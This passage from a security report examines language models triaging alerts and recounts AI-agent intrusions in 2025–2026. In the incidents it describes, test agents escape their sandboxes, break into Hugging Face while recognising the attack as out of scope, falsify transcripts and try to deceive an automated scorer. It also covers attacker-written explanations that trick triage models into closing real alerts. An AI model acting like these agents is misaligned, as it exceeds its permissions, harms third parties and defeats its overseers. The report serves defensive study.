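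The $40 covers only the text of the events, and investigating them takes more tokens. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to triage alerts. They used between about 5,100 and 33,400 tokens per alert. At those rates, using the model to investigate each of the 100,000 remaining events separately would cost between about $1,000 and $6,700 a day, which is one reason to group events into alerts first.

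Speed is also a constraint. The shorter of the two times Canale measured was 0.9 seconds per event. At that rate, reading 100 million events would keep more than 1,000 copies of the model busy for a full day. His conventional detectors could process the same events for about three cents of computing.

Even a defender with the strongest model therefore usually has a weak detector in front of it, and attacks that the detector misses never reach the model. Canale's complete system found 88% of attacks of the types he had used to tune its rules but only 17% of attacks of ten other types, and adding Gemini 4 changed neither figure. He also tested Gemini 4 behind each of two detection stages, with 3.3 false alerts a day reaching analysts in both cases. The system found 37% of attacks with the simpler stage and 67% with the better one.

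If prices fell a hundredfold, reading everything would cost $400 a day, which many companies could afford. But the base-rate problem would then apply to the language model. With 100 million events a day, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 1,000 false alerts a day.

### How often the model closes a real attack

Canale tested triage on two simulated days with 73 attacks at a 200-person company whose systems resemble those Google has publicly described. He also simulated a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, so that employees sometimes had good reasons to behave unusually. The detection stage found 39 of the attacks. For each alert, the language model received up to 25 events and background on the people and machines involved. It labelled the alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence level. A "benign" label with at least 70% confidence closed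 the alert.

| Who reads the alerts | Attacks that reach an analyst | False alerts a day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 53% | 32.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 30% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with safeguards | 38% | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, with severe alerts bypassing it | 41% | 2.0 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 with tools to search the logs | 41% | 9.3 | 9 of 39 |

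The safeguards let a model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detector's risk score was below 0.9. Without them, both models removed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also closed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks that the detector had found.

The defender could also have reduced the false alerts by raising the detector's threshold. With the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the detection stage alone would have found 41% of the attacks at no more than 10 false alerts a day. Gemini 4's list of alerts was shorter but contained no more attacks. On this evidence, a language model allowed to close any alert is hardly better than a stricter threshold.

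Every event the models cited was in the alert, and on real attacks more than half of those events belonged to the attack. The models often found the right events but misjudged them. Background information helped, since flash-lite kept only 21% of attacks when Canale withheld details of people's roles and working hours.

Canale also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on alerts with known answers, leaving out some types of attack. After one pass through the training data, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about those types, and after a second pass only 13%. When reinforcement learning followed the first pass instead, the model did worse, wrongly closing between 43% and 86% in six runs. The reward may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a true one. It earned half a point for sending a true alert to review and nothing for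 sending a false one. If an alert has probability p of being true, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. Most defenders would want a person to look at an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. A fivefold penalty for closing true alerts had mixed effects, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

The simulation made the defender's job easier in some ways, with about 49 attacks a day, far more than 200 people would normally face, and complete logs from every system. When Canale ran his detectors on real authentication logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they found the simulated intruders' activity only once with a limit of 100 false alerts a day.

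Tsegai and colleagues tested five methods on 1,247 alerts from recorded telemetry of a four-day test attack. Of these alerts, 225 were related to the attack, and every method wrongly dismissed at least 40.4% of them. The simplest method, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, did best. A method that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An intruder who can delete the log entries around their activity may therefore cause the model to dismiss the alert, although the experiment did not test this. Asking the model to review its own answer corrected 16 decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

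Tsegai and colleagues then split the work among three roles. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The judge may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the investigation has been thorough enough. This reduced the share of attack alerts missed to 3.1%, with 18.4% of all alerts going to analysts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in this sample. A filter that passed on all alerts from those two rules and no others would have missed only 2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. So the result is weak evidence about attacks that resemble ordinary work.

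### Explanations written by the attacker

Some of the text in an alert comes from the attacker. An intruder names his programs and may have to type a reason when he asks for special access. In one test, Canale filled such fields with fixed phrases that told the language model to treat the activity as harmless. This hardly worked, as Flash-lite closed one attack because of the phrases and Gemini 4 closed none.

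In a second test, an attacking model wrote a text, received only the verdict and tried again. Flash-lite closed the alerts for 19 of the 46 attacks without help from the attacker. The attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts, or 30% within eight attempts with the safeguards. The attacker had less success against Gemini 4, which closed the alerts for 4 of 28 attacks without help. The attacker got it to close 17% of the others at the first attempt, and three further attempts did not raise that figure. With the safeguards, 8% of the attacks succeeded.

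The texts that worked gave an innocent explanation for the activity, and the model accepted it. They contained no instructions, so telling the model to treat every field as data does not protect against them. The model can still accept a false explanation that it treats as data. Sommer and Paxson described a semantic gap between detecting an anomaly and knowing what it means, and here the attacker fills that gap.

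The attacking model was flash-lite itself, a small model on a limited budget, so a stronger model might do better. As in ZERO-APT, the attacker also got immediate feedback and could keep trying after being caught, which a real intruder usually couldn't.

### When attacker and defender use the same model

In part of that test, flash-lite was both attacker and reader, but the attacker did not exploit this and sent every attempt to the defender's reader. A more careful attacker would test explanations on his own copy of the reader and send only the one it accepts most reliably. He would still have to guess the defender's instructions to the model, the background information and the other events in the alert. If those guesses are close, his copy should predict the defender's verdict well. In one of Canale's repeated runs, the triage model's verdict did not change on any of the 169 alerts, though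 Gemini 4 was less consistent in later tests.

Rehearsing on a different model seems to work less well. Canale tried the texts his attacker had written against the two Gemini models on a version of Qwen3-4B that he had trained for triage. That model closed 5 of 34 attacks without any added text and 11 when the attacker could choose the best text for each attack, so most of the attacks still failed.

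Studies of other tasks show more clearly how often different models fail together. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small models from separate training runs and made two versions of each, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They measured how often each version answered more than 3,000 prompts designed to get around its refusals. A correlation of 1 would mean two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. The average was 0.984 for two versions of one model, 0.811 for models trained separately on the same data and 0.779 for models trained on different data. Two security products built on the same base model may therefore have nearly the same weaknesses. Separately trained models differ more but still have much in common.

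Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of buying from more than one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed in their errors more often, even when their makers and designs differed. A defender who buys two of the best models may therefore get less variety than one who buys two weaker ones.

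A defender may be able to measure how much a set of models differ before paying for them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how differently 38 models generate text by testing how well a compression program could use one model's answers to shorten another's. After correction for chance, the pairs that differed most agreed on wrong answers about half as often as the pairs that differed least. The overall association was modest, but it had the same direction on all ten sets of questions.

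*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on robust ones. An attacker would therefore do best to test attacks on the most robust model available, whatever model the defender uses. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability, so the most capable model is not necessarily the hardest to hijack.

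Lohn's case for layered defence assumes that the layers fail independently, so shared weaknesses undermine it. In one of his examples, each of ten defences fails 43% of the time, but the chance that any of five attacks gets through all ten is 1 in 1,000. If all ten relied on the same language model and failed together, a single attack would have a 43% chance of getting through.

### Limiting what the attacker can influence

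The most direct remedy is to accept an explanation only if it is confirmed by records the attacker cannot write to. If a user claims someone approved his work, for example, the system can look for a record of the approval. This fails if the intruder also controls an account that can create the approval, but taking over that account is another step the defender may notice.

Canale's recommended system makes many decisions without the language model. It sends rare and severe alerts straight to an analyst, along with any alert whose risk score is at least 0.9. The model may close any other alert only if it is at least 90% confident. Over three simulated periods, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of the model's answers. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed many alerts about real attacks,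 but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. On three new periods, which Canale generated after finalizing the design, it lost four attacks.

He also tested this system against the adaptive attacker, which tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. In two cases Gemini 4 closed the alert the attacker had targeted, but another alert remained whose text the attacker could not change. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because an attacker who succeeds a third of the time would still fail seven times in a row about 6% of the time. An attacker who imitates normal behaviour well enough to keep his risk score below 0.9 can also get more of his alerts sent to the language model, where a false explanation may help him.

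When several models disagree about an alert, taking a majority vote can be a mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but nobody knows in advance which model to trust on a legal question. A defender doesn't need to know this for an alert, because he can send it to an analyst whenever any model's answer is against closing it.

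The results of Tsegai and colleagues show what this rule might achieve, although their five methods all used the same model. Forwarding every alert that at least one method flagged would have caught 88% of the attacks, compared with 60% for the best single method, but would also have forwarded 14% of the harmless alerts. All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts, when about nine would be expected if they had failed independently. Unanimous answers from different models can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models share some confident errors, though there were too few examples to be sure.

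Failed attempts to deceive the model can also expose the attacker. In Canale's test, over 80% of the texts led the model to classify the activity as malicious. On a real network, each of those verdicts would alert an analyst. If the analyst stopped the attacker after the first failure, the attacker's success rate against flash-lite would be 22% instead of 56%. The system should therefore keep every verdict and treat changing explanations for similar activity as suspicious, even if the model accepts the last one.

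An attacker who rehearses on the same model may need only one live attempt, which leaves the defender no series of failures to notice. Using varied models helps here too. Suppose a rehearsed explanation always deceives the attacker's practice model and deceives a different model a third of the time. If the defender secretly picks one of the two at random for each alert, the explanation works two times in three. If the defender closes an alert only when both models classify it as harmless, the explanation works one time in three, but analysts have to read more false alerts.

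## What intrusions by AI agents in 2025 and 2026 show about detection

In July 2026 AI agents running on two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a real company, unlike the simulated one that Canale attacked. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, and it already used language models to triage its security telemetry, much as Canale had in his tests. Hugging Face and OpenAI later published detailed accounts, which describe the intrusion from the victim's side and the developer's.

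### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to produce a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous work to measure the models' full capability. It later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these tasks caused most of the trouble.

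The agents worked in separate sandboxes, isolated machines with no direct connection to the internet. They could reach a server that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board. From 8 July they also exploited flaws in this server to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board up to 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators, who work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

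On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, a Saturday, an agent uploaded a dataset that made the program processing it return files from Hugging Face's server, including production credentials. That afternoon another upload made the program run an agent's commands. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator access to several clusters, groups of servers that the company manages as one system.

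Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. According to the company's explanation, which appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had taken over a sandbox that a third party had left open on the internet and directed the attack from there. Responders retrieved some of the sandbox's logs while stopping the intrusion. The daily totals below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

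| Day | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox, setting up a command channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading through the clusters |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, securing access, cleaning up |

The agents were inside Hugging Face for only the last two and a half days, so its detectors had little chance of picking up the first 4,900 actions. The count of 12,700 for the remaining actions is a minimum, because the company could count only what it recovered.

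### Why the alert woke nobody

Hugging Face gave the first public account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company said that its anomaly-detection pipeline uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise, and that correlating those signals had flagged the intrusion.

Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and commentators have described its findings on detection in two ways. According to noze, several layers of the security system raised signals, including the analysis of running programs and the SIEM, which collects logs from many sources and searches them. But the severity of the alerts stayed too low, and the signals were not combined while the attack was going on. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, insists that detection did not fail.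 In this account, the AI system did combine the signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but it neither raised the severity nor paged the on-call team.

The software probably connected the signals during the attack, as the first statement implies, but left the result at a severity level that didn't alert anyone. That would make the accounts consistent. An early article from the security training institute SANS says the intruder was active over a weekend before anyone noticed. One of the fixes Hugging Face listed on 16 July was to make sure that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that it had not done so before.

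The delay mattered because the agents were fast. According to noze, they gained administrator rights over several clusters at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, so an analyst who opened the alert at eight on Monday morning would have been 33 hours too late to prevent it. The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut the network connection. Hugging Face therefore needed at most about two and a half days from the first break-in to notice the intrusion and stop it. Most of the damage had happened on the first day, though this response time might be good by the standards of human intrusions.

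A severity level works as a second threshold. If the detector finds a share d of attacks, and the on-call team hears in time about a share e of those, the defence stops at most a share d·e of all attacks. Canale and Tsegai and colleagues measured how often a language model wrongly closes an alert. Here the alert was not closed, but an alert that waits until Monday has much the same effect. A more capable language model might have rated the alert higher, but only if a model set the severity rather than a fixed rule.

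The volume of activity should have made this attack easier to notice than most. Suppose that Hugging Face logs 100 million events a day and that each of Saturday's 7,677 actions left one event. A poor detector that flagged 10% of malicious events and 1 in 100,000 benign ones would have raised about 768 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so 43% of its alerts would have been true. If the intruder had needed only ten actions, the same detector would have raised about one true alert and 1,000 false ones. The log volume is an assumption, but the attack clearly produced enough events to remove much of the base-rate problem for a day.

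Most of that noise came from failed attempts. Hatagale notes that only 56 of the actions, about 0.3%, copied data out, and that most of the others achieved nothing. If each action had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alert, 12,700 actions would raise about 13 alerts, while 56 would have only a 5% chance of raising any. A more capable attacker might therefore raise fewer alerts without trying to hide, because it makes fewer mistakes.

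Even so, Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, reports that the reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Judging events together helps most when each signal is weak, and Hugging Face's software seems to have done so. Lee helped write a post-mortem of the incident for security chiefs and advises readers to discount his enthusiasm for it.

### What ordinary controls blocked

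Several of the agents' attempts ran into restrictions unrelated to anomaly detection. In an early upload, the agents tried to make Hugging Face's server fetch its own cloud credentials, but a list of permitted addresses blocked the attempt. They then switched to reading local files, which the list did not cover. Later they tried to make changes through the cloud provider's interface, but its permission rules blocked every real change, according to Hatagale. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a server's temporary credentials but could use them to read little beyond that server. These rules worked equally well whatever model was behind the request.

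Elsewhere the controls were missing or wrong. Hugging Face had mistakenly given one shared credential administrator rights over several clusters, so whoever stole it controlled them all. The agents also found a signing key that let them issue their own access tokens. A system that checks only whether a token is valid can't distinguish these from real ones. This kind of mimicry takes very little effort, because the attacker doesn't have to study anybody's habits. The defender can still check whether the token comes from an unusual place, and Hatagale recommends an alert for that.

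The agents' commands travelled through ordinary public services, such as text-sharing sites, and through datasets on Hugging Face itself. These services have good reputations, so a detector that looks for suspicious addresses won't flag traffic to them. A company whose customers upload datasets all day can hardly treat another upload as abnormal. It might notice a server that normally only processes datasets contacting a text-sharing site every few seconds, but only if it had a baseline for each type of server.

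The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. According to the Hugging Face statements quoted by Schneier on Security, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to contain ExploitGym and similar challenges, along with their solutions. The company found no changes to its public models or datasets.

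The limited damage is little evidence that the detection came early. The agents had administrator access for a day and a half and could have done far more. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the timeline told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to Hatagale, the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud provider in a test mode that reports what a command would do without running it. An attacker who wanted to delete the company's data could have done so in less than two and a half days.

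### The alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had warnings well before Hugging Face did, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw both the notes and the forbidden internet access.

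On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert because something on the research network was scanning for open ports, the points at which a computer accepts connections. The responders traced the scan to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

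The detector raised an alert within a day, and the people who triaged it had the most important facts. They probably decided as they did because the agents had been told to attack software as part of the test, so scanning a network did not look out of place. In the terms used earlier, P already contained much of Q. A more sensitive detector would not have helped, because the dispute was over what the agents were allowed to do, which more telemetry could not settle.

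The agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July and triggered another alert the next day. This time the responders found a user account that the agents had created and signs that they controlled the whole server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the paths the agents had used and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents had new ways onto the internet and a new message board, which held messages in folder names instead of in files. OpenAI's incident response leaders had not yet understood the significance of the messages. The research model had also trained while the earlier board existed, which in effect gave it practice.

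OpenAI had fixed the specific weaknesses but let the same kind of attacker try again. In the experiments described earlier, an attacker that could learn from being caught did much better than one with a fixed plan. The agents at OpenAI did not need information about why the first route had closed, because hundreds of them could look for another.

The alert that finally exposed the attack on Hugging Face came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to the services that control access rights inside OpenAI. While investigating, the responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with another company. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the same credentials. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer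 asking about its own data.

Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion, and OpenAI, the agents' developer, identified the intruder a week later. Hugging Face had only the traces on its machines. OpenAI had far better evidence in its transcripts, in which, as Wijk and colleagues describe, the agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical and joined in anyway. But the transcripts were no help until somebody looked at them.

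OpenAI has since tested the review model it offers to customers on transcripts from the incident. In preliminary experiments, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested. This is encouraging, but these runs were all known attacks, and without a false-positive rate nobody can judge how much the reviewer would have helped in June. In any case, an outside attacker with an open-weight model would not install such a reviewer.

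OpenAI also found some obvious signs of the agents during its clean-up. On 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards. A research job has little legitimate reason to create an administrator account, so a simple count of new accounts might have exposed the agents earlier than a model trained to recognise their reasoning.

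### Reading the traces afterwards

Hugging Face's responders wanted to use language models to work out what the thousands of recorded actions had done. They first sent the material through commercial services to frontier models, which noze and Hatagale both identify from the timeline as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The services' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker writing it.

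The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. The agents had cut much of their data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the team later recovered. GLM-5.2 worked out the encoding and recovered the key, which the agents had left scattered through their logs. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

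GLM-5.2 is probably weaker than the models whose traces it analyzed, so a defender can evidently reconstruct a stronger model's attack with a weaker one. But this task was much easier than detection, because the responders already knew an attack had taken place and had logs from the machine the attackers had used to direct it. Nearly every entry in those logs was malicious. In the example above, a live detector would have had to find such entries among 13,000 times as many harmless ones.

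The responders also had time to correct mistakes. If the model misread a command, they could check its answer against the company's own logs and ask again. A live detector that needs an hour to decide may be correct and still let the attacker reach the next cluster. The leaked key also helped the responders. If the agents had used proper encryption and kept the key secret, neither GLM-5.2 nor a more capable model could have read the encrypted data.

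The incident shows only that a language model, helped by several conventional detectors, connected the signals of an attack by very capable agents. It does not show how a weaker model would perform during a live attack, because Hugging Face's disclosure does not name the model that triaged its alerts.

Even with GLM-5.2, parts of the logs remained confusing. They contained the agents' comments to themselves and pieces of test code that looked exactly like rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside an operating system. Lee reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't tell the test code from real rootkits. The agents caused this expensive false positive without intending to mislead anyone.

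The security company Elastic has matched the stages of the attack to its existing detection rules and says they already cover such behaviour. This is plausible because the individual steps were familiar. But the comparison doesn't show how soon the rules would have raised an alert or how often they fire on a normal day. Hatagale proposes a better test, in which a defender replays the recovered actions, notes which one first triggers an alert, and checks whether the same rule also fires on Tuesday's legitimate data processing. On the figures above, an alert at action 6,000 would have arrived on Saturday, and one at action 14,000 on Sunday, after the agents had gained control.

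Traces typical of machines might give a detector something new to look for. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee helped to write, lists parallel execution, repeated actions, invented log entries and routes that a human would not take. These signs are useful on a network where only people work. They will become less useful as companies run their own agents, as OpenAI already did on its research network, because those agents also act in parallel, repeat themselves and work through the night.

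### What the agents were hiding, and from whom

Hugging Face believes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the code that marks a task as solved. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the code by cheating.

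At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not a human reader. The agents put considerable effort into hiding from the scorer rather than from Hugging Face's security team, which limits what the incident shows about stealth.

The agents took some precautions on the network, such as encoding their data, sending results in a way that avoided some of the usual logging and, on the last day, cleaning up after themselves. But hundreds of agents made thousands of failed attempts in two days, which no intruder worried about discovery would do. By the square-root law, these agents would have had to give up most of their speed to stay hidden. Detection that never raises an alert is still worth having if it forces a hidden attacker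 to take months over what an open one does in 13 hours.

The agents also found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run, which affects how far defenders can trust their telemetry. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs. Either way, a record that passes through the agent's own sandbox is weaker evidence than one made by the machine that carries out the command.

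### Who noticed, and how long it took

The other well-documented case had human organisers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of important decisions. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them, and notified the affected organisations.

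In the GTG-1002 case, the model's developer, Anthropic, discovered the attacks. It could see one customer directing attacks on many organisations, whereas each victim could see only the requests that reached its own network. The attackers had tried to look legitimate by telling the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, so the case is better evidence than the Hugging Face one about detecting disguised attackers. But the disguise was meant to fool the model and Anthropic, and Anthropic could detect the attacks only because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the victims would have had to detect the attacks without Anthropic's help.

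The known delays vary a good deal, partly because they measure different things:

| Activity | Who noticed | What gave it away | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic, the developer | Suspicious use of its service | Unknown |
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server, 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, both developer and victim | Port scan | 1 day, but the run continued |
| The same takeover, in its full extent | OpenAI | Server failure | 9 days |
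| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | Correlated signals from several detectors | At most 2½ days |
| The same break-in, traced to its source | OpenAI, the developer | Alert about other activity, then matching credentials | 9 days |

The two nine-day delays are the most worrying because OpenAI owned the machines the agents ran on and had access to their reasoning. The strength of OpenAI's models had little to do with either delay. In June the first alert came promptly, but its recipients underestimated it. In July a second alert led to the right answer within about a day, but only because the agents had meanwhile started to attack something else.

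These cases are a poor sample of intrusions by AI agents because the table includes only intrusions that someone detected. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, 10 of them noisy and 90 quiet, and that defenders detect 90% of the noisy ones and 5% of the quiet ones. They will know of 9 noisy intrusions and 4 or 5 quiet ones. About two-thirds of the known intrusions will then be noisy, although nine-tenths of all intrusions are quiet. A defender who studies only the known cases will conclude that AI agents are easy to detect, even though the overall detection rate in this example is only 13.5%.

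In the incidents at Hugging Face and OpenAI, an obvious sign drew attention, whether a port scan, an overloaded server or several detectors reacting at once. An agent that had practiced its attack on a copy of the target and then used a stolen credential only a few times a day might have produced none of these signs. The closest tests of such an agent so far are laboratory studies of adaptive attackers.

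## Whether defenders hold the strongest model

An agent that patient would be less worrying if defenders always had a better model than its operator could get. The companies that develop the strongest models can partly ensure this by giving security teams early access and withholding dangerous functions from everyone else. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, published in August 2026, argues that trusted defenders should have frontier models before attackers use them on a large scale.

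The head start helps only if defenders use it before attackers get an equally capable model from somewhere else.

### Who gets access and what it unlocks

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first members included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members were to use the model to look for weaknesses in their own and open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its use. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*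 (2026) mentions a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

In October Anthropic expanded a separate programme to which any security team can apply, and said it would move the Glasswing members into its highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these rules, as they stood in early December 2026:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Users |
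|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, building detectors, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Applicants must prove their identity, and organisations must confirm that they use certain account protections. From 15 December, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant login. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

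OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and building detectors, while Red is for authorised test attacks and vulnerability research. Only organisations can apply for Red. Members get "reduced refusals", which means that a model answers security questions it would refuse from the public, but this doesn't apply to every model. At the end of November OpenAI listed these settings:

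| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public restrictions, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Public restrictions | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Separate approval |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the level of cyber capability that OpenAI calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When Astra launched in September, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would review code for security but not write exploits. OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions to a group of testers first and then to Blue members. Fortune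 reported that the company declined to name the testers. Nearly three months after the launch, Blue members without Red approval could still use Astra only under the same restrictions as the public.

An approved defender may therefore still lack the strongest model for the job. A blue team investigating an intrusion has to choose between GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with no reduction in refusals.

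Approval for special access matters less for everyday detection. Anthropic says its public models can triage security alerts, but an attacker can use the same models to rehearse an explanation for his activity. Special access makes a difference when an alert contains attack code, because a public model may refuse to examine it, as Hugging Face's responders found.

### Flaws found and flaws repaired

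The published results mostly concern vulnerabilities. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), from the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, reports that some Glasswing participants found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how severe they were or how many have been fixed. One participant, Booz Allen, said a single analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

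Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By 22 May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had confirmed fixes for 97 of them, about 6%. The low figure is not surprising, because the project had launched only six weeks earlier and, as Anthropic points out, finders customarily wait 90 days before they publish a flaw. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticized Anthropic for not releasing details and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published more, but in November it lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

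Later tests leave some doubt about how much stronger the restricted models are. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test with 1,829 known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, about 150 more than Opus 5.5, which found 81.3% with its safeguards off. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic rates the two as roughly equal on its other evaluations. Members may therefore benefit more from the lighter restrictions than from a more capable model.

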